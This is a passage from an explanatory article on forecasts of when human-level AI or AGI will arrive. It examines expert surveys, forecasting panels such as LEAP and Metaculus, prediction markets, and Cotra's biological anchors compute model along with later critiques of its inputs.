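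Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to notice or explain the conflict. It has several possible explanations, each of which a future survey could test.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation may have allowed for wars, bans or economic collapse. If so, adding the same assumption to the full automation question should close the gap. But respondents would have to think disruption extremely likely to produce a gap this large. Cutting a 30% chance within 20 years to 2% would take a 93% chance of a disaster that prevents automation altogether. This calculation is rough, since the two medians come from different people, but it is hard to believe that typical AI researchers consider disaster that likely.

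Question order is a more promising explanation. Respondents had to consider particular jobs, including one of the hardest to automate, before giving a date for full automation. If this made them more cautious, people asked about full automation first should give earlier dates for it, and people who first have to name the hardest task they can think of should give later dates for HLMI.

Even if the order explains the gap, the earlier date isn't necessarily right. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of real obstacles they would otherwise overlook, which would make 2116 the more considered answer. Or it may lead them to fixate on one unusual job and forget how much else could change in the meantime.

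Respondents may instead be reacting to the name "high-level machine intelligence" and paying little attention to the definition. The name suggests a very clever computer, but the definition also requires machines that can lay bricks and nurse patients more cheaply than people can. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it "a very high bar" because it covers all tasks, including those that are not intellectual. If respondents are reacting to the name, changing the definition but keeping a similar name should make little difference, and the 2019 results fit this. Zhang and colleagues used the name "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks, yet their date of 2060 was almost the same as those from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which required every task. But these were separate surveys, and they were not designed to test the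 effect of the name.

Finally, researchers may really believe that a job is more than the tasks in it. Someone might think that machines could do each of a hospital manager's tasks and still be unable to run a hospital. If researchers believe this, the gap should remain even when both questions have the same introduction and assumptions, and people who answer both should stand by their two dates. But this view would be odd given the definition of HLMI, because deciding which task to do next and fitting the tasks together are themselves tasks.

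Grace and colleagues also estimated the date without using either wording. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then projected the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but both milestones depend on the slowest area of AI, and a projection for one area is weak evidence of when the slowest will catch up.

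Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same one and pools the answers, giving each equal weight. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He pooled them partly because other writers tend to quote only one of the two dates. Of the seven academic works he found that reported either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one also gave the later date, 2116.

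The pooled date of 2073 better represents the whole set of answers, but few respondents hold that view. On full automation in particular, they fall into two groups. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities they gave for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. A combined forecast reaches 50% roughly when the two groups are equal in size, even if hardly anyone gives a probability near 50% for that year. He recommends quoting the years when the forecast reaches 20% and 80% instead of a single date.

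### The 13-year jump

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The expected wait shrank by about a third in both cases, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

Chance is unlikely to explain the change in the HLMI date. Among people given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that a difference this large would arise about once in 10,000 surveys if opinion had stayed the same. The organisers invited authors from six venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, but the 2023 respondents from the original two gave similar answers to the other respondents. The organisers also changed the order of some questions, which leaves slight doubt because the answers seem so sensitive to such changes.

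The obvious explanation for the change is that researchers were responding to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 the following March. Their forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was only one year. Compared with the 2016 respondents, those in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years sooner but gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in both surveys. People who worked out a date for HLMI by considering when AI would master one task after another would be unlikely to answer like this, so the HLMI date seems to reflect a more general sense of how fast the field is moving.

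Of these surveys, only Zhang and colleagues' followed the same people over time. In 2019 they asked some of the researchers who had answered in 2016 about HLMI again. The year by which the group's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The expected wait therefore grew from 46 years to 57 while AI was improving quickly.

This group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the researchers had become more pessimistic. It is stronger evidence that individual answers are unstable, because an average can shift by 14 years by chance only if the people surveyed give very different answers from one occasion to the next. The large sample in 2023 makes the change since 2022 much more reliable, but not any one researcher's date.

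### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how the choice of people can affect the result. They wrote to attendees of meetings on AGI, participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. About 65% of the AGI attendees replied, but only 10% of the Greek association's members did, so the AGI attendees made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Their median date was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited researchers.

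The Expert Survey's organisers avoid much of this problem by writing to every author they can reach. They also pay respondents and keep the invitation vague, describing the topic in 2023 only as "the future of AI progress". In AI Impacts' comparison, a similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response rate of 4%, compared with the Expert Survey's 15%. But 85% of those invited in 2023 did not take part, and their views may have differed from those of the respondents.

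To check whether people who had not replied differed from those who had, the organisers collected public information about them. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. This last group matters most for the dates, because researchers educated in Asia consistently expect HLMI earlier than those educated in North America. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those educated in North America. If everyone had replied in 2023, the 50% date for HLMI might therefore have been slightly earlier than 2047.

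These checks can find only biases that show up in public information. Two researchers of the same age, sex and education may still differ in how interesting they find the future of AI, and the more interested one may be more likely to reply. To measure this, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the additional respondents answer differently. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

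### Research skill and forecasting skill

AI researchers know better than most people what current systems can do and which problems have been hard to solve. That knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next few years of their own specialism. When HLMI arrives also depends on how much companies invest, how cheap computing becomes and how quickly robots improve, and few researchers study all of these. A career in research also doesn't give people much practice at estimating the probability of distant events.

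The researchers disagree so widely that many of them must be badly wrong. When the organisers asked in 2023 for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of respondents gave 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more. This is easy to miss in the published graphs, which show a narrow band around the combined forecast. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it became narrower in 2023 only because more people took part. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

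The average of many poor answers can still be accurate if the errors cancel out, as when some researchers are too optimistic and others equally pessimistic. The effects of wording don't cancel out, because they push most respondents in the same direction. Surveying another ten thousand researchers would give a more precise average for each question, but the dates for tasks and jobs could remain just as far apart.

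## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction markets

Survey organisers choose people for their knowledge of AI, which doesn't guarantee that they forecast well. Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction markets are designed to correct this. Some recruit superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on questions since settled. Organisers often repeat a question so that forecasters can change their answers as AI develops, and many ask for written reasons. They also reward accuracy, for example with points or money.

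These methods still produce very different dates for AGI. In early December 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 15 April 2030 for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. An expert panel's answers from that spring imply a date of about 2057.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

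Suppose Carla believes there is a 70% chance that a company will release a new model this year. If she forecasts 70%, she will score 0.09 if the release happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Forecasting either 90% or 50% would worsen her expected score to 0.25. Without the squaring, she would expect 0.42 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%, so the rule would reward her for overstating her confidence.

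A forecasting score of 0.21 could be excellent or terrible, depending on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow would not be impressive. Scores are useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

Scoring does much less to keep forecasts of AGI accurate than it does for short-range forecasts. Metaculus will keep its question open until December 2199 unless AGI arrives first, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2060 may never learn their score. Even when the question settles, it will provide only one result, which can make a sensible forecast look foolish. Organisers therefore have to rely on people's records on short-range questions, which may be a poor guide to how well they predict something unprecedented decades ahead.

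Betting real money doesn't solve the problem, because traders could earn interest on that money elsewhere. A contract might pay $1 in 2050 if AGI has arrived by then. At 4% interest, 39 cents in the bank would grow to the same $1. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, even a trader who is certain of AGI by 2050 has no reason to pay more than 39 cents for the contract, and that price would look like a 39% chance.

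### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest standing panel is LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and other fields. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer.

In its first wave of questions, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Nine months later, 264 of the experts and superforecasters answered again. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who took part cannot explain the rise. Still, 74% of them stayed within one point of their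 first answer.

That second round was part of wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and also asked about AGI. By LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work. Panellists first estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does.

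The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread these answers as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so each probability has to be multiplied by 0.8:

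| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The 62.5% figure is halfway between the experts' answers for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability rises steadily between those years, the experts' date is about 2057. The same correction would move the superforecasters' date later than 2047.

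This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 60%, 80% and 100%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances for 2050 are 12%, 72% and 50%, with a median of 50%. Finding LEAP's exact date would require multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

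LEAP's question also depends on the panel's future opinion. This lets panellists judge systems that nobody foresaw when writing the definition, but a divided panel could delay the answer for years after some members thought AGI had arrived. Answers to such questions are also easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the organisers reported these shares as probabilities. If all the panellists are sure that 60% of the panel will choose "slow", they consider a majority for "slow" certain, not 60% likely. The institute changed its wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

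The next wave ran until 10 June and covered AI's dangers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute planned to cover AI's benefits after that. The AGI dates from wave 8 therefore don't reflect anything that happened after 11 May 2026.

### Metaculus and its definitions

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its users have been forecasting two kinds of AGI since 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier target. For both questions a single system has to meet every condition:

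| Ability | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to; reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the exam | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam questions and 90% on average |
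| Learning or physical skill | Learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment |
| Programming | No condition | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |

The harder question can be settled by a demonstration of a system that meets all the conditions, by a credible statement from a system's developers that it would meet them, or by a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts.

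In 2020 the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. It had moved to 2040 by October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The later forecasts have gone back and forth:

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Middle half of the forecast for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | 2026 to 2038 |
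| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 2028 to 2045 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 2029 to 2041 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2028 to 2036 |

In December 2026, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was 15 April 2030, having returned to where it was in February 2025. The expected wait still fell between those two forecasts, from about five years to a little over three. It is hard to tell how much of the movement comes from people changing their minds, because the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 and Metaculus, unlike LEAP, doesn't require the same people to keep answering.

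A system could meet all four conditions for general AI and still be unable to do most jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that none of the conditions requires a machine to work independently on a long project or produce a new scientific idea. Leading models already average over 90% on MMLU, but they lack much of the judgement needed for professional work. The rules would even let developers settle the question with a credible statement about their own product.

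The same conditions could also exclude a system that most people would call AGI. An AI that did every office job better than people would fail if it couldn't put together a toy car. It could also fail because of mistakes in a test's answer key. If 30% of the official answers in one MMLU subject were wrong, a machine that got every question right would score 70%, below the required 75%.

Something similar may have happened with weakly general AI. In February 2026 Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said that AI had met every condition except the Atari game. Mollick credited the successes to three different models, but the question requires one system to meet every condition. Newer models could probably manage all three. The question was still open months later, and few developers have a reason to spend money on proving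 that their latest model can learn the Atari game.

The condition based on the Loebner Prize is also a problem because the contest was last held in 2019. Another question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. No large real-money market has terms close to those of LEAP or Metaculus. The American exchange Kalshi has a related contract, which the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices in April 2026 that implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

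The contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has built AGI, whether or not anyone else agrees. It would pay nothing if Google built AGI and OpenAI made no such announcement. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2029, which suggests roughly 30% by the end of that year. The traders may have given a higher figure only because they expected OpenAI to claim AGI under a looser definition.

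The website Manifold has markets with more suitable terms, but people trade in play money. *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus conditions and gave an average year of 2036 in April 2026. The average tends to be later than the median here, because a small chance of a very distant date raises it. *AGI When?* concerns a demanding Turing test, and its average year moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 the following May. No obvious event in those five months should have delayed AI by 14 years, so the price probably reflects the traders' incentives more than the prospects for AI.

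### The 2022 tournament and Samotsvety

Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including AI. They worked in teams and wrote down their arguments. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

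The forecasters predicted when one AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Only nine of the two dozen experts who answered specialised in the subject, but their median was also 2046. The forecasters separately predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists.

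Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, published its estimates in January 2023. It defined AGI as AI that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts.

| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Bostrom says AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | Bostrom says AGI exists | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
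| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes Samotsvety's Turing test | 31% | 63% | 81% |

Metaculus, the tournament and Samotsvety used definitions that differ in important ways, though 80,000 Hours treats them as the same. The tournament's definition didn't require a robot to build anything, so it should have been easier to meet than the Metaculus one. Yet in October 2022 the tournament's superforecasters expected it to be met in 2060, twenty years after the Metaculus date for general AI.

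Samotsvety's forecasts had changed quickly. In its previous round, the group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, almost the same chance it now gave for arrival by 2030. Samotsvety (2023) warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. This could make the dates too early, but it probably doesn't explain the change, because nearly the same people took part in both rounds. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, a month after the tournament's forecasters stopped updating their answers.

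A follow-up to the tournament shows how much the choice of test matters. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, whereas the tournament's superforecasters had given the system that passes the four tests a 50% chance by 2060. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up had more respondents and they weren't rewarded for accuracy. Still, many of these forecasters evidently thought AI could pass the tests long before it could replace workers.

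### Why the panels disagree with specialists

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In LEAP's 2026 results, superforecasters expected it three years earlier than the experts. Both groups now differ much more from forecasters who specialise in AI timelines than from each other. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030 and Eli Lifland's was the start of 2035, while the LEAP experts' forecasts imply about 2057.

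Differences in definition explain little of this gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland require AI to equal top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard of skill than LEAP's. LEAP adds conditions on cost, commercial availability and the panel's agreement. These could delay its date by some years, but two decades would be a very long time for a company to leave such a valuable system unsold or too expensive to use.

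The specialists also do not seem to have much information that the panels lack. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament had months to exchange arguments in teams, but they still disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

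One team traced its disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members who expected AGI soon pointed to the impressive models of the previous year or two, and some thought larger models would be enough, without a new theoretical breakthrough. Other members replied that people had made optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years and repeatedly overlooked obstacles, and that current methods might have limits that more computing power cannot remove.

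Both approaches are reasonable, but they lead forecasters to interpret the same news differently. If AI improves quickly for a year, someone following the trend will expect AGI sooner, while someone taking the long view may see another burst of progress like that of the 1960s. The long view works well for many short-range political questions because forecasters can check how often similar events have happened, but AGI has no obvious precedent. Specialists such as Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect AI to speed up AI research, and a forecaster who doubts this will usually give a much later date for AGI even after seeing the same test results.

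Specialist forecasters are probably subject to the same selection bias as the heads of AI companies, and Lifland was one of Samotsvety's leaders. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters chosen for their record on world events are less likely to share this bias, but many know less about AI.

Knowing which expert to trust would still leave a wide range of dates. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts. The other half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed in their own answers.

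## Forecasts from the computing power AI may need

Members of a forecasting panel can choose a date by any method, so it is often hard to tell why two of them disagree. A forecast that multiplies several separate estimates is easier to examine, because anyone can change one estimate and recalculate the date. The most influential forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when a developer could afford enough computing power to train a "transformative" model, one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Her median was about 2050.

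Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power a brain uses as it runs. Cotra estimated training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI used about 10²³ operations, a 1 followed by 23 zeros, to train GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020.

Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how much computing the largest developer could afford in each later year. The forecast date is the first year in which that developer could afford the required amount.

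### How much computing the training might take

The human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it as a guide. But training a brain could mean one person's upbringing or the whole of evolution. Cotra made six estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

The lowest estimate is based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. By Cotra's central estimate, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because AI learns less efficiently than people. A person would need about a hundred such lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text, and babies may be born with knowledge that a model has to learn, such as what a face looks like.

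Cotra still thought the result was probably too low. In 2019 DeepMind had spent about $1 million and 10²³ operations on training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. If a few hundred times as much computing had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's and reduced the probability she gave to requirements up to 10²⁷ operations.

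The highest estimate adds up the computing done by every nervous system since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumed that the typical creature resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations. Engineers could probably use less computation, since natural selection works through huge populations and noisy signals of success.

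The other four anchors take the brain's speed from biology but estimate the amount of training from experience with neural networks:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate. P is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α determine how many training examples a model of that size needs. With α at about 0.8, a model ten times larger needs roughly six times as many examples.

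H, the effective horizon length, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience the model needs before a developer can tell whether a change to its weights has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a company might wait years for it. In subjective time, Cotra's short horizons last up to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years. The genome anchor uses a long horizon but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

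The table combines Cotra's probabilities with median requirements from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
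| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The probabilities are Cotra's own judgement, and she expected other people to choose different ones. When she released the report as a draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its estimates were "very much in flux".

### From an amount of computing to a year

Developers can train more capable models each year because they spend more money, each dollar buys more computing, and better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year t in which

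D(t) × Q(t) × A(t) ≥ R

D is the number of dollars a developer will spend on its largest training run, Q is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Multiplying the three gives the effective compute. R is the computing power needed with 2020 algorithms.

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.

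If all three inputs grow at steady rates, the crossing year is

t = t₀ + log(R / C₀) / log(g)

where C₀ is the effective compute that a developer can afford in the starting year t₀, and g is the factor by which it grows each year.

Suppose a developer can afford 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2025 and needs 10³⁴. Spending rises by 50% a year and a dollar buys a third more computing each year, so the computing the developer can buy doubles annually. Algorithms improve by 30% a year, which makes g equal to 2 × 1.3, or 2.6. The developer needs 10⁸ times as much effective compute, which takes 8 / log₁₀(2.6), or about 19 years, so the crossing year is 2044.

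The next table changes only the yearly gain from algorithms:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Wait from 2025 | Crossing year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2× | 26.6 years | 2051 |
| 1.3× | 2.6× | 19.3 years | 2044 |
| 2× | 4× | 13.3 years | 2038 |
| 3× | 6× | 10.3 years | 2035 |
| 10× | 20× | 6.1 years | 2031 |

Raising the yearly gain from better algorithms from 1.3× to 3× brings the crossing nine years closer. A mistake about the computing requirement matters less. If the developer needed ten times as much computing as estimated, the crossing would come 2.4 years later with the 1.3× gain and 1.3 years later with the 3× gain.

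The example leaves out Cotra's limits on growth. At her rates, spending would reach 1% of GDP in the early 2040s and could then grow only as fast as the economy, which greatly delays the dates for the anchors that require the most computing power.

To produce probabilities, Cotra replaced the single value of R with the range of estimates. The chance that developers can afford a transformative model by a given year is the share of that range they can afford by then. Epoch AI gives the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded. The probability can never exceed 90%, because she gave a 10% chance that every anchor was too low and assumed that, in that case, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

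Cotra's model can give very different results with other people's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared her figures with those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Using the superforecasters' median answers in her model cuts the chance by 2050 from about 46% to 20%. Much of the difference arises because they expected hardware prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did, though they also expected faster gains from algorithms.

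### What happened to the inputs after 2020

Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the premises of Cotra's report have held up six years later. AI has improved largely because developers used more computing power, and the improvement has been smooth enough to measure. But he thinks the report's median forecast was about twenty years too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

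Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the forecast against the outcome. Alexander instead compares it with specialists' current forecasts, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The forecast's median of 2050 is later than that range, but earlier than the date of about 2057 implied by the LEAP experts' answers.

It is easier to check the inputs. Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data:

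- **Hardware prices.** Cotra was nearly right. A dollar has bought roughly 35% to 60% more computing each year, and her forecast implied 32%.
- **Spending.** Cotra correctly expected a rapid rise until 2025. Spending has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so it will exceed her forecast if it doesn't slow to her later rate of doubling every two years.
- **Length of training.** Developers have also been running their chips for longer on each model, which Cotra left out.
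- **Algorithms.** Cotra expected gains of about 30% a year, but the data suggested 200%, which means that efficiency tripled annually.

Alexander writes that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year when forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. The 3.6 figure may be a mistake, because he also gives it as the actual growth in computing power before any gain from algorithms, and Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5. If it is, the forecast was even further off than he says.

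Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a leading model of 2012, with 44 times less computing power, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had been able to work directly on this narrow test. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

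Her adjustment explains only some of the error. Halving every 16 months means a gain of 68% a year, which would give a crossing year of 2040 in the worked example, compared with 2035 for a threefold gain each year. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains.

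Evidence about how much computing power AI needs is harder to interpret. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor must be wrong, because AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the time it takes to get useful feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks a model eventually learns to do. She explicitly allowed that training on short problems might produce a model that can solve long ones.

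### How fast algorithms improve

The corrected figure is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold yearly gain, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated a threefold one from the prices of openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

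Other methods give much higher estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the computing power needed to match an earlier model's ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Developers can match an existing ability partly by training on a stronger model's outputs, so the computing power needed to reach a new level of ability may fall more slowly.

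A newsletter from Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. In the worked example, the crossing year is 2038 at twofold and 2029 at fiftyfold. This range covers only uncertainty about the past rate, not about whether that rate will continue.

The same newsletter points out that some algorithms give larger gains when developers use more computing power. This is a problem for the crossing formula, which treats algorithms and computing power as separate inputs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such cases are typical, some of the measured progress in algorithms came from building larger models, and that progress would slow if computing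 power grew more slowly.

Better training data also accounts for some of the gain, perhaps most of it. Developers may run out of ways to improve data sooner or later than they run out of better algorithms, so this affects how far a forecaster should extend past measurements, though not the measurements themselves.

### Other explanations for the late date

According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra had used single values for progress in algorithms and hardware prices when she should have used ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical specialist forecast. A range for algorithms that included threefold yearly gains would have given those dates more probability, even with the same central estimate. This seems the most useful criticism, because Cotra could have acted on it in 2020 without knowing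 the correct rate.

In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on a different explanation from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had to estimate how efficient the AI of 2020 was compared with the brain. Schneider-Joseph quotes a figure of roughly 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten, though the neural-network anchors use a central factor of only ten. Cotra based her estimate partly on how human inventions compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys or solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

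That matters because the formula counts improvements in algorithms from 2020. If R describes the algorithms of some other year, the calculation starts from the wrong year. Over twenty years, gains of 30% a year multiply efficiency by about 190, and threefold yearly gains multiply it by about 3.5 billion. The objection means that R was much less certain than the careful arithmetic suggests, though the mistake could have made the date either too early or too late.

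Another reader suspected that social pressure had shaped the conclusion. The reader argued that if Cotra had assumed faster progress in algorithms, she might have changed other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. The reader did not accuse her of dishonesty, but she evidently had plenty of room to adjust the result. The reader noted that her 2022 update included about five changes that brought the date closer, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

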